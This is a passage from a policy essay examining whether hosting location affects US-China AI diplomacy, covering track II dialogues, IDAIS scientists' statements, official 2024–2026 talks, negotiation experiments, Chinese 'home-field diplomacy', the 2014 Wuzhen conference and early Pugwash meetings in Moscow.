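Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos on how it understood particular topics. Meserole thought the most useful ones covered how AI systems fail. A Chinese memo describing those failures gives American officers less reason to assume that China will deploy a system without safeguards, and so less reason to rush to deploy their own.

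The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, started with simple hypothetical cases because they took people "out of our scripts". The cases included an accident with an AI-enabled conventional weapon, AI-generated disinformation and the use of AI in connection with nuclear weapons. Schneider wrote them so that nobody could tell whether China or the United States had made the mistake. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. The two sides took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider learned from how their worries differed.

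The third method was a shared glossary, which the teams published in August 2024. Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the terminology group in 2023, said the work continued at a time when more substantive dialogue had become difficult. For instance, the group tried to find out why the two sides understood "meaningful human control" differently, without necessarily settling on one definition.

Ryan Hass, who moderated the webinar, said the participants had discussed a war between their own countries and how AI could be used in it. Kahl said they had looked for where they agreed and disagreed on limits to AI in national security. But he gave no example of a disagreement, and both men had reason to speak well of a project they helped run.

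R. David Edelman, another American participant, was less flattering in the Brookings podcast recorded in Geneva in 2026. He said the dialogue rested on mutual interest because the two governments don't trust each other, and he called such conversations hard and halting. He was struck that people in Beijing admitted their own government couldn't keep up with AI. Edelman considers that remark a cliché in Washington, but it is more candid when made about a one-party state.

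Schneider's remark about scripts is the stronger evidence, because it suggests that participants in third countries still recited their governments' positions until someone gave them another way to talk. She also said that throughout the dialogue, the United States had published policies on the military use of AI that people could discuss, while the American team was still waiting for China to publish equivalents. Meeting in Munich or Dubai evidently didn't remove that gap.

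In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl noted that the dialogue had identified this as an area of agreement. The experts may have shown each government that the other would accept the idea. But the Pentagon had already committed to it in its 2022 nuclear review, so if the dialogue helped at all, it more likely helped secure China's consent than America's.

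### Export controls in Beijing

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a nonprofit in New York, and the China-U.S. Green Fund organised the eighth round of the digital economy dialogue in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. The talks were off the record, but the organisers published an agreement (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy*, 2025).

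Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded US forces in the Pacific and later served as director of national intelligence, led the American delegation of eight in Beijing. The other Americans came from business, think tanks and Stanford University. The Chinese delegation was about twice as large and included the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, the dean of Peking University's school of integrated circuits and an executive of a company that makes silicon wafers. Many of these people stood to gain or lose from the rules under discussion.

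In the agreement, both sides said they expected American limits on the most advanced AI chips to continue, perhaps with exceptions for chips that weren't at the leading edge. They said the limits had at first held back Chinese models, but Chinese companies had responded by raising money, speeding up research and using more domestic chips.

Each side also conceded a weakness. The Americans recognised that China's controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, were hurting the American chip and defence industries. The Chinese acknowledged that those controls could reduce their own producers' market share. Neither point was secret, but negotiators don't usually volunteer such admissions.

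The participants then recommended that the two governments:

- replace broad restrictions with permits for chips whose uses don't affect national security
- set up a joint technical group to clarify which exports need a licence
- create a process for taking companies and technologies off control lists
- agree not to conduct cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure
- start a high-level dialogue on loss of control among leading AI labs and safety experts, protected from disputes between the governments

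The proposal on cyberattacks is the most surprising because it concerns what armed forces and intelligence agencies do to each other. The IDAIS scientists who signed a statement in London six months later asked for protection only against non-state actors. On this point, the text agreed in Beijing dealt more directly with relations between the two states.

Several of the other proposals suited the hosts, since China wants fewer export controls and Chinese companies want to come off the American lists. A Chinese speaker who complained about chip controls in Beijing would have been repeating government policy. The harder questions for that audience would have been how many restricted chips Chinese companies had smuggled in, or which ones the Chinese military was using, but the agreement mentions neither. It does criticise both governments in general terms for measures that disrupted business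 because officials didn't understand the supply chains, and calls their existing contacts on the digital economy "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically constrained".

The text is an imperfect record of the conversation for two other reasons. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, the day before the dialogue ended, and postponed several of their trade measures, so the participants were talking while tensions were easing. The text also mentions a TikTok deal that came after the dialogue, so the organisers were still editing it then, and some of the wording may come from emails sent after the Americans had gone home.

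In July 2025, Concordia AI and its partners held a crisis workshop in Shanghai that covered early warning, a subject closer to security. Discussing early warning in detail means considering which failures a government would admit to a rival and how quickly. Fourteen months later, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for early warning. There is no sign that the workshop led to the agreement, but organisers could evidently put the subject on an agenda in Shanghai before it was official policy.

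A track 1.5 dialogue with the Asia Society, an American organisation, also took place in Beijing in August 2026. Dialogues that include serving officials can therefore work there too, although officials are the most likely to keep to an approved position.

### The official talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The official US-China meeting in Geneva in May 2024 did not go well, which suggests that neutral ground is not enough to make people more open. The delegations met behind closed doors, but the Americans brought technical experts, the Chinese brought diplomats, and the two sides wanted to discuss different things. Afterwards, the US government said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese government said it had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry.

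Hass, who once handled China policy at the White House, called the attempt "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast. He blamed poor preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations about the agenda and the outcome. He did not blame the location, and a better one probably would not have helped. Both governments bluntly raised the subjects that mattered most to them, but neither got an answer it wanted.

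In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to new government talks on AI, which began that September in the United States as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman who called the meeting the first AI dialogue under that trade mechanism. The earlier Geneva talks were held outside it. The spokesman didn't name the city or describe what anyone had said about AI.

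The change in who handled the talks may have mattered more than the change in where they were held. In 2024 the foreign ministry spoke for China. In 2026 the commerce ministry reported on the talks, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became their main American spokesman. Trade officials on both sides had met many times by then and had other deals to protect. The disadvantage was that they had to divide their attention between AI and tariffs. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What will the November China–US AI dialogue discuss?"), a post by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites someone involved on the Chinese side who said that time had been very short. The negotiators left specific questions for November.

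Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described China's one-page account as "light on details".

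It is unclear whether the incident channel works yet. In *中美AI“拐点”?* (2026) ("A turning point for AI in China and the US?"), an early October programme by the Chinese state broadcaster, CCTV, Kevin Rudd, the global president of the Asia Society, said he understood that the channel was already running. A month later Bessent was still describing a direct alert channel as something the coming dialogue in Shenzhen would create, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Perhaps officials had opened a telephone line or named contacts but hadn't agreed when to use them.

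Yuyuan Tantian lists the questions that would remain. The two sides have to define a major risk and decide which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They then have to agree on which incidents to report, how fast and with what information, and on what happens if one side stays silent. These questions are awkward wherever the two sides meet, because a company may not want its own government, let alone a foreign one, to know about an incident.

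Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), gives only the American side's version.

Bessent described the understanding in two ways that don't quite match. The first is that a human must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The second is that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Under the second version, a commander could approve an attack and then let drones choose their own targets for a week. The first would seem to forbid that, or at least require a person to approve each choice. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans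 in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

Even so, the understanding on military AI that Bessent described goes further than the Lima agreement, where the only firm commitment covered nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi reached that agreement in a third country, Peru, while the broader understanding, if Bessent's account is right, came out of a meeting in China.

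On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said the H200, one of Nvidia's second-tier chips, remained the best that China could buy with a licence, after Trump had taken a "very firm line". That suggests chip controls came up at the meeting, though AsiaOne doesn't report them as part of the conversation.

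It is less clear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese business outlet Caixin that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. A caption beside his article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), still described the dialogue as due that month. By early December there was no public report that it had happened, and neither government had announced a result. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

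### What makes people speak openly?

The Chinese expert Xiao Qian has taken part in both of the main unofficial dialogues, attending the first Brookings round in 2019 and the digital economy talks in Beijing in 2025. Liang Zheng, a colleague from Tsinghua, was also at the Beijing talks. So the Chinese side does not keep separate groups of people for meetings abroad and at home. The subjects of those meetings differ more clearly.

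Chip controls and military AI are both sensitive, but for different reasons. The American rules on chips are public, their effects on companies are visible, and the Chinese government wants foreigners to hear its objections. People can have a long and useful argument about them without disclosing secrets. But a serious discussion of military AI soon reaches questions that only someone with secret knowledge can answer, such as whether a particular missile can choose its own target.

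Much of the subject can still be discussed publicly in China. In the Tsinghua essays, which Xiao and colleagues published in Beijing in June 2026, Sun Chenghao writes that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communication systems is unrealistic and that both countries should consider the benefits of using AI there as well as the risks. He suggests using unofficial dialogues to work out which other strategic weapons should stay under human control. But he also advises the governments to build on principles they already share and not to rush into detailed military talks, advice that would limit a meeting in Geneva as much as one in Beijing.

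Chinese state television also discusses military AI, but with foreign examples. The CCTV programme described an incident, first reported by CNN, in which a chatbot misidentified a merchant ship's cargo and American forces prepared to board the ship before an officer checked the report. It also quoted the US defence secretary on making his forces "AI-first". The passage contains no comparable example from the Chinese armed forces. An American visitor in Beijing would probably find it easier to discuss American mistakes with military AI than Chinese ones.

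The same difference appeared within a single hour at the 2025 webinar. The three Chinese experts, who joined by video from China, disagreed openly about whether AI would soon match human intelligence. Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies doubted that current methods would reach that level, while Xiao said some Chinese scientists strongly believed they would. Then a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared. Nobody answered at first. Schneider joked about the silence, said no one there could speak for either country's military, and then discussed published US policies. None of the Chinese experts replied before the moderator moved on, though two of them answered a more general question about an arms race.

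The webinar was public, but the same people had discussed nuclear weapons in private. Confidentiality matters, but meetings have offered it both in China and elsewhere. The Beijing talks were off the record, the Shanghai workshop used the Chatham House Rule, and the Brookings teams had their own privacy rules. China's secrecy laws make promises of confidentiality less reassuring, but those laws still bind Chinese participants when they meet in Dubai.

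The choice of participants explains more than the choice of venue. The Geneva talks were held in a neutral place behind closed doors, but they had the wrong mix of people and failed. Brookings and Tsinghua kept fairly stable teams, and Xiao described a wider pool of more than 20 Chinese experts who contribute even when they can't attend. These experts hold their own meetings between rounds, so much of the Chinese side's thinking for a dialogue in a third country takes place in China. The dialogue moved online for about two years during the pandemic, and Meserole believes it survived because earlier dinners and side conversations had built enough trust.

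Relations between the governments can also matter more than the venue. Xiao said new sanctions made the conversations harder, and Sun's essay links the room for cooperation to Trump's wish to look like a peacemaker. The participants in Beijing in 2025 benefited from good timing, and moving a round to Singapore would not have made up for holding it when relations were bad.

On this evidence, the subject best explains how openly people speak, specifically whether an honest answer would expose a secret or criticise the speaker's own government. The participants come next, followed by confidentiality, which every serious meeting needs. The venue affects whether the right people come more than what they say once there. It can therefore limit which subjects are discussed, since a former Pentagon official may agree to discuss nuclear war games in Munich but refuse to do so in Beijing.

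That ranking is a judgement based on a handful of cases, and most of the people describing the meetings helped run them. Brookings and Tsinghua could test it better than anyone because they have a stable group, a set of war games and 14 earlier rounds for comparison. They could play one of Schneider's scenarios in Beijing and another of similar difficulty in a third country, with the same players, to see whether the Chinese or American experts became more careful, or whether some of the Americans declined to come.

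## Does the host shape the result?

In one set of laboratory experiments, psychologists found that people bargained better on their own ground, but nobody has run the same war game in Beijing and in a third country. The experiments are weak evidence about scientists writing a joint statement, where the hosts have more direct ways to influence the text than feeling at home.

### Experiments on home advantage

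Negotiators believed in home advantage long before anyone measured it, and columns such as Tufts Magazine's *My Place or Yours?* list its benefits for dealmakers. *Location in negotiation* (Brown and Baer, 2011) tested the belief in three experiments. Pairs of students negotiated the price of coffee. Influence At Work's *Will having the home field advantage help you hit an influence home* describes the deal as a yearly supply contract between a student buyer and a student seller.

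The researchers gave one student 20 minutes to settle into an office so that the student would feel like its resident. The student chose a chair and posters, put their name outside, wrote a schedule on a board, checked email on the computer and received a key. The researchers told the visitor that the other student had the office because of an unrelated data-entry job. In a neutral condition, participants believed the other person had no lasting claim to the room and had just arrived a little earlier.

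Residents got better prices than participants on neutral ground, who got better prices than visitors, so being at home seemed to help and visiting seemed to hurt. In *Playing hardball in negotiations*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Baer says that people negotiating at home can expect to claim 60 to 160 percent more value than the visitor. If the two were dividing $100, the resident would get between $62 and $72.

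Brown and Baer thought confidence might explain the gap. They had students fill in a questionnaire before bargaining, and differences in confidence accounted for only part of the effect. They then gave some visitors a fake assessment and told them it showed strong negotiating skills. *Negotiation Logistics*, advice from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, says the home advantage disappears when visitors raise their confidence, but Brown and Baer write only that the boost "can help overcome" it.

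The best evidence against a home advantage comes from chess. Zak (2023), in *Where to Compete?*, analysed 113,189 games from the Israeli leagues, played at 133 clubs between 1998 and 2021. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After adjusting for the players' ratings, age and other differences, Zak found that playing at home changed the expected result by −0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. Playing white, and so moving first, added 0.039 in the same analysis. Zak repeated the analysis in 288 reasonable ways and never found a home effect that was statistically significant at the 1% level. An earlier study of Swedish leagues also found no home advantage.

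Zak's chess result is compatible with the coffee experiments, because a guest may accept a worse price to avoid seeming rude, while a chess player never has to ask an opponent for anything. The result does suggest that people don't simply think better on familiar ground. In sport, much of the home advantage seems to come from crowds, referees and tired visitors, and it shrank when stadiums were empty during the pandemic.

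Greenaway and colleagues (2016), whose work Zak discusses, found that teams were more productive in rooms marked as belonging to a group than in neutral rooms, and that it made no difference whether the group was their own or another. This is a reason to doubt that a neutral room automatically brings out people's best work. The researchers measured productivity, not candour, so their result isn't a reason to avoid Geneva.

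### Why a statement is different from a price

When two students bargain over the price of coffee, every dollar one gains comes from the other. Scientists drafting a statement mostly want the same thing, a text that important people will sign and governments will read. They can still argue over which dangers come first or whether to mention open-weight models, but someone who loses one of those arguments can often get a change elsewhere in the text.

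A scientist can also refuse to sign without losing much personally. If Geoffrey Hinton had left his name off the Shanghai statement, the hosts would have lost more than he did. That gives a famous visitor bargaining power that the students in the borrowed offices lacked. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are also unlikely to lose confidence because a colleague has set up the room, though a junior researcher might.

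The sides are also less clear at an IDAIS round than in the experiments, where the room belonged to one of the two people. Andrew Yao may agree with Bengio about loss of control and disagree with another Chinese scientist about regulation. If the discussion is in English, some Chinese participants are in a sense visitors even in Beijing.

Zak cites Taylor and Lanni (1981), who studied a resident's advantage when groups of three make a decision together. Deciding as a group is more like the scientists' work of agreeing on a text than haggling is, but a group of three is much smaller than the two or three dozen people who sign an IDAIS statement.

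Influence At Work, a firm that teaches persuasion, infers that the host's advantage would be larger in a real office than in one borrowed for 20 minutes. Perhaps it would, but Brown and Baer isolated the feeling of owning a room, and hosts of international meetings usually rely on other advantages too. The experiments left out most of what a real host controls. The resident student didn't choose the visitor, write the contract or brief the press afterwards.

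### Home-field diplomacy

Chinese officials and scholars call using these advantages *zhuchang waijiao*, or home-field diplomacy. Foreign minister Wang Yi used the term in early 2014 for two upcoming summits in China, according to *China's "Host Diplomacy"* (2015), a paper from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. The phrase has since become routine. At a foreign ministry briefing in December 2023, a state radio reporter used it for events such as that year's Belt and Road forum (*毛宁:2023年中国元首外交亮点纷呈*, 2023, roughly "Mao Ning: a bright year for China's head-of-state diplomacy").

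The Shanghai paper's author doesn't count every meeting held in China. The government must be able to play an important part in the event and use it to advance national interests. A country that only provides a venue is "unworthy" of the term. The author recommends work at three stages:

- Before the event, the host should choose the topics and win support for them.
- During it, the host should keep participants on those topics and prepare for distractions.
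- Afterwards, the host should make sure that somebody carries out the final document, which should serve the host's interests as well as reflect "the development direction of the times".

Outside events can seriously distract from a meeting. Before a security summit in Shanghai in May 2014, rioters in Vietnam attacked Chinese businesses during a dispute over the South China Sea. The summit still produced a Shanghai Declaration, which the author counts as a success.

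Choosing the topics may be the most important of these advantages, because it also means leaving topics out. Wei (2011), in *国际议程设置* ("International agenda-setting"), calls this the "second face" of power between states. Wei, then at Shanghai International Studies University, also argues that experts, campaigners and the media, not just governments, can get a subject onto the international agenda if they attract enough allies. The scientists in IDAIS are trying to do this with loss of control over AI.

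The Russian scholar Lexyutina (2024), in *Дипломатия принимающей стороны Китая* ("China's host diplomacy"), treats the Chinese concept of host diplomacy as a special form of diplomacy, to be considered alongside newer forms such as sports and digital diplomacy. Any government that bids for a summit hopes to gain from it, but Chinese authors discuss the technique unusually openly.

By the Shanghai paper's definition, the World AI Conference is home-field diplomacy, and the two Chinese IDAIS rounds probably aren't, because no ministry is known to have run either one. But the paper also recommends building "dual-track" platforms where think tanks supply ideas for official diplomacy. A Chinese official who had read it could see a scientists' dialogue as useful in that way, whatever the scientists intended.

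### The draft under the door in Wuzhen

The clearest example of a Chinese host overreaching is the first World Internet Conference, held in Wuzhen, Zhejiang, from 19 to 21 November 2014. At 11pm on the second night, organisers slipped a draft "Wuzhen Declaration" under guests' hotel room doors, according to Silicon Republic's *China slides internet declaration under conference attendees hotel room doors*. They wanted any revisions before 8am, but many guests had already checked out.

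The nine-point draft called for the world to build an internet governance system of "multilateralism, democracy and transparency". "Multilateral" in this context usually means that governments decide. Many engineers and civil society groups prefer a "multistakeholder" system, in which they also have a say. CircleID's *Community Statement Presented at Wuzhen Summit* (2014) records that official remarks at the conference had already used the draft's phrase. The guests were therefore being asked to endorse their hosts' language as their own.

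One guest, Izumi Aizu, sent the organisers a polite email objecting to the declaration, beginning with the timing of the draft. Aizu also thanked them for a "wonderful event", praised the open discussions and agreed with the conference's theme. The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller later circulated the email (Mueller 2014, *Community Statement Presented at Wuzhen Summit*). It is timestamped about 10am in Wuzhen, two hours after the deadline.

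The organisers never adopted the declaration, which began with a statement that the conference had been "successfully held". The declaration's failure became one of the main foreign news stories about the event. The Register's *Culture CLASH* (2014) published the text under a headline about the conference spurning it.

The deadline for comments may have been due to disorganisation as much as trickery. In *Statement to present at World Internet Conference @ Wuzhen* (2014), James Seng, a participant, described a chaotic registration on arrival, repeated apologies and volunteers who mostly didn't know what they were doing. He thought the organisers had put together in under 90 days an event that normally takes three to six months. According to CircleID, many people also couldn't come because the invitations arrived late. Still, haste doesn't fully explain the deadline, because organisers who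 wanted real comments could have collected them by email over the following week.

The Shanghai paper warns that China still lacks experience in hosting multilateral events, including in setting agendas and coordinating with other participants, and advises the government to reach agreement with them beforehand. The paper is dated June 2015 but refers to a November 2014 summit as still to come, so the warning probably predates the night in Wuzhen.

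For the December 2015 conference, which Xi Jinping attended, the organisers chose a different form of text, an "initiative", translated in DigiChina's *Wuzhen Initiative* (2015). A host can issue an initiative without every guest's agreement, which avoids the problem of 2014 but gives the text less authority. The same organisation's later AI safety framework, World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being*, lists its contributors by name, including Zeng Yi, who has signed IDAIS statements, and experts from universities in Brazil and Russia.

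### Who held the levers at IDAIS?

At Wuzhen, the organisers controlled the drafting and the timing, but they needed the guests' consent, and the guests withheld it. Organisers can use drafting and timing in the same way at any meeting that ends in a signed text.

| Lever | Beijing and Shanghai rounds | Ditchley, Venice and London rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Guest list | Presumably the organiser and local partner; the state could refuse approval or entry | Presumably the organiser and local partner; the state could refuse visas |
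| Timing | Shanghai round ended the day before the World AI Conference | Ditchley statement came out just before Britain's AI summit |
| Chair | Not public | FAR.AI facilitated at Ditchley; others not public |
| Drafting | First drafter not public | Participants in London, over three days; first drafters not public |
| Translation | Translators not public | Translators not public; CHAI and Tsinghua AIR published the Chinese texts |
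| Press | Organisers in English, Chinese media in Chinese | Host institutions in English, Tsinghua in both languages |
| Money | Sources not public | Sources not public |

Nobody outside the meetings knows who wrote the first draft, and that is the most important gap in the evidence. People usually amend a draft instead of starting again, so the first author chooses the subjects that everyone else argues about. The host had considerable influence if a Chinese partner wrote the draft in Beijing, but may have had very little if the Safe AI Forum's staff wrote it.

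The process at other rounds at least looks very different from the one at Wuzhen, because guests had time to object to wording they disliked. In London the participants drafted and signed their statement over three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS. In Venice the scientists spent the first day discussing early warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, and Tsinghua AIR reports that these discussions became the basis of the statement.

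But the Venice example also shows how much the statement depends on who chooses the sessions. Early warning and verification were on the first day's programme, and both became main parts of the statement. Under China's conference approval rules, a partner might drop a topic before any foreign guest sees the programme, and the drafts would not show the omission.

In Shanghai, about half of the signatories from mainland institutions worked at the two local partners or at Fudan University. This doesn't prove that the partners chose guests to sway the result, since organisers everywhere invite people who live nearby. A local majority can't outvote the visitors, because anyone can decline to sign, but it can make a lone objector feel unreasonable.

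English and Chinese accounts differ on who hosted the Shanghai round. The website of the series, International Dialogues on AI Safety, lists the Safe AI Forum as the host and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute as a partner. Gu's report for Huanqiu lists the Qi Zhi Institute first among three organisers, ahead of the Safe AI Forum and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Gu also calls the text the "Shanghai Consensus", which gives the city more prominence than "consensus statement" does. Neither version is false, and each institution probably gained some credit with its own audience.

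Gu didn't soften the content, though. The article warns of catastrophe and compares the red lines agreed in Beijing to the magic headband that restrains the Monkey King in a classic Chinese novel. If the hosts used their advantage with the press, they seem to have used it more to get credit than to censor.

Whoever pays for flights and hotels can decide how many people come and from how far away. Under the Chinese law on foreign nonprofits, the Safe AI Forum would have had to pay for any registered activity through its partner's bank account. That would let the partner see the budget and give it some power to delay payments, but not necessarily a say in the statement.

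### Does a permanent organiser weaken the host?

IDAIS's local partners change from round to round, while the American organiser keeps the contacts, the earlier drafts and the knowledge of who objected to what. FAR.AI, the organiser at the time, also facilitated the Ditchley meeting, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

This continuity limits what any single host can do. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* explains that the Venice agenda came from the Beijing red lines, not from an Italian programme. If a partner kept a subject out of one meeting, it would probably return at the next one, in another country. Wuzhen had no such check, because the same organisers controlled the next conference.

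The Safe AI Forum can't hold a round in China without Chinese cooperation. If it wants to return, it has a reason to avoid embarrassing its Chinese partners, in London as much as in Shanghai. Those partners can therefore influence meetings held outside China. There is no evidence that this has changed a statement, but the organisers would be more likely to leave out a sentence themselves than to wait for a complaint.

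The organiser, the Safe AI Forum, also has views. It exists to reduce extreme risks from AI, and some of its own people sign the statements. Chinese participants could reasonably see it as a Western host wherever the meeting is held. For them, a round in Shanghai might be the only one where an institution from their own country has some control over how the meeting is run.

### Western hosts have interests too

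Britain used its position as host much more successfully at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 than China had at Wuzhen. The British government chose the subject, the guests and the venue, and on the first day it published a declaration supported by 28 countries, including China, and the European Union. Diplomats had evidently settled the text in advance. This was more courteous than slipping a paper under the door, as at Wuzhen, but the declaration still suited Britain's ambition to lead on AI safety.

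If holding the Shanghai round just before the World AI Conference helped the Chinese government, timing the Ditchley statement for the British summit helped the British government in the same way.

It is harder to tell whether the host shaped the London meeting. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and emphasised threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Fourteen months later, the scientists met in London and signed a statement about those same two threats. If the same sequence had happened in Shanghai, many Western readers would have suspected that the host chose the theme. The alarm over AI hacking that spring is a likelier explanation, and a fair reader should consider equally ordinary explanations for the themes of the Chinese rounds.

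Italy had less obvious influence in Venice. It held the G7 presidency that year and had made AI one of its themes, but no public evidence connects the government to the round. The Berggruen Institute, which owned the building, had more to gain, and its magazine published Gardels' praise for the result. A private foundation that wants to be known for bringing great minds together has reason to want an impressive statement, but little reason to care what the statement says about China.

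The hosts differ mainly in what they can do to someone who resists. A British foundation or a Chinese institute can stop inviting a difficult guest, but the authorities above the Chinese institute can also refuse a visa or end a local scientist's career. Participants can take that possibility into account even if neither has happened at an IDAIS round.

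## What did earlier scientists' meetings gain from rivals' capitals?

Nuclear scientists who met in Moscow and Beijing gained access to people they would probably not have met elsewhere, including weapons designers and serving officers. They also had to put up with delays, minders and suspicion at home. It is much harder to tell whether meetings in capitals changed policy more than meetings in Canada, Austria or California did.

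### Pugwash and its patron

In July 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others called on scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the hydrogen bomb. Russell's circle in London then had to find a place and someone to pay. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist from Cleveland, offered the money if the scientists came to his lodge in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village. The shipowner Aristotle Onassis made a similar offer for Monte Carlo. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) recounts that the organisers didn't want a sponsor with conditions and planned to meet in New Delhi in January 1957. Then the Suez Crisis made travel too uncertain, and they accepted Eaton's offer. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union, the United States and China, met at the lodge. It was the first of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs.

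Eaton was a bigger political problem than the location. He openly admired the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and told American television viewers that their government spied on them more than the Gestapo had spied on Germans. In 1960 he accepted the Lenin Peace Prize. Newspapers often mistook his opinions for those of the scientists. He paid for the first, second and fifth conferences, and gave $10,000 of the $24,000 raised to send Americans to the third.

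American members of the organising committee feared that the public would see them as "Eaton's puppets". Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote to Joseph Rotblat, the conferences' secretary general, that scientists who want to rouse public opinion can ignore doubts about their respectability, but a channel between governments needs the trust of people in power. In autumn 1960 Rabinowitch and two colleagues announced publicly that Eaton could no longer fund any conference. So Pugwash had lost credibility in the United States before it met in a communist country. But independence from Eaton also had drawbacks. Rotblat thought poor organisation had made the 1959 conference at Baden, near Vienna, less effective when the scientists met without Eaton's money and secretaries.

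Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) write in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* that the conferences changed venue every year. The first five were in Canada or neutral Austria. Over the next two decades the scientists met in the Soviet Union (Moscow and Sochi), Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and in London, Venice and Munich. They also met in non-aligned countries, including Yugoslavia in 1963 and India in 1964. By 1977 the conference had grown to 223 people from 47 countries.

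During the 1960s the host country's science academy usually paid for the conference. This gave the series steadier funding, but in communist countries the academy was also the scientists' link to the government. But the host didn't necessarily control the agenda. Eight months before the Sochi conference, the American physicist Bernard Feld was collecting his colleagues' comments on topics he wanted to propose, such as a freeze on offensive and defensive missiles (Feld (1969), in *Nineteenth Conference, Sochi, USSR, 1969 February-1971 January*).

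Rotating the host country did not keep China in the early Pugwash conferences. *Between Pugwash and the Party-State* (Barrett, 2022) describes an "on-again off-again relationship" between the two. Chinese scientists stopped coming after 1960, as Beijing fell out with Moscow, and stayed away until the 1980s. Moving the meeting to Yugoslavia or India could not bring them back, because the Chinese government objected to more than the venue.

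### Moscow, 1960

Soviet members of the committee offered Moscow for the sixth conference because the others had all taken place in the West. In September 1960, however, Eaton told the news agency UPI that the scientists were going to Moscow because the State Department would not let Chinese physicists into the United States. Rabinowitch and his colleagues replied that nobody had looked into an American venue, so this was apparently not why the scientists chose Moscow. Eaton's explanation was still plausible, since Washington did not recognise the government in Beijing, and he had given dinners in New York for Soviet visitors whose visas didn't allow them to travel further.

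The organisers had planned the conference for April but postponed it because too few Americans who were both friendly to Pugwash and well connected in government had accepted. Numbers mattered more than usual because a small American group facing a large Soviet one in Moscow would have looked bad in the United States. Sachse thinks an April meeting might have cleared up some technical disagreements about monitoring a nuclear test ban before the great powers' summit in Paris that May. But the summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a scientists' meeting would hardly have prevented that.

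Over the summer more Americans withdrew. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who was advising John F. Kennedy, explained to frustrated British and Soviet colleagues that scientists feared attacks at home during the presidential campaign. The committee discussed moving to Vienna as neutral ground, or bringing forward a planned conference in the United States to balance the one in Moscow. It kept Moscow and waited until after the election.

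Twenty-five Americans attended from 27 November to 5 December, according to The Harvard Crimson (1960). The delay from April had one large benefit, because Kennedy had just won the election. Two of the Americans there soon joined his administration, Wiesner as science adviser and the economist Walt Rostow as deputy national security adviser. In April they would have been professors supporting a candidate. Adams, in *Reflections 1957-2003*, remembers a feeling in Moscow that official attitudes might now change.

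The Soviet participants included Anushavan Arzumanian, who sat on the governing body of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and directed its institute on the world economy and international relations, according to his obituary in the Pugwash newsletter (1965). Wiesner and Rostow also met Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister. Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger later wrote that the two Americans urged Kuznetsov to release the surviving airmen from a reconnaissance plane that Soviet forces had shot down in July. Kuznetsov warned that the Soviet Union would respond if Kennedy rearmed on a large scale. Rostow answered that any new American weapons would make deterrence more stable, but Kuznetsov was not convinced.

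The Soviet government freed the airmen in January 1961, days after Kennedy took office. Khrushchev had his own reasons for making a gesture to a new president, so the visitors deserve little credit. But they had heard a senior official's reaction to the new administration's plans before the inauguration, which they could hardly have done at a meeting in Nova Scotia.

The conference itself was less revealing. The Soviet delegates argued for general and complete disarmament and an end to nuclear tests, positions the Communist Party had given them beforehand. Some Americans were still impressed. Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, came home convinced that the terms available would only get worse if governments waited. The Soviet central press gave the event modest coverage, mostly reporting the participants' praise for Soviet achievements in space and the arrival of Eaton, the guest whom the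 Americans most wanted to hide. Holding the meeting in Moscow had given the hosts a chance to publicise him.

### Did Soviet scientists speak more freely elsewhere?

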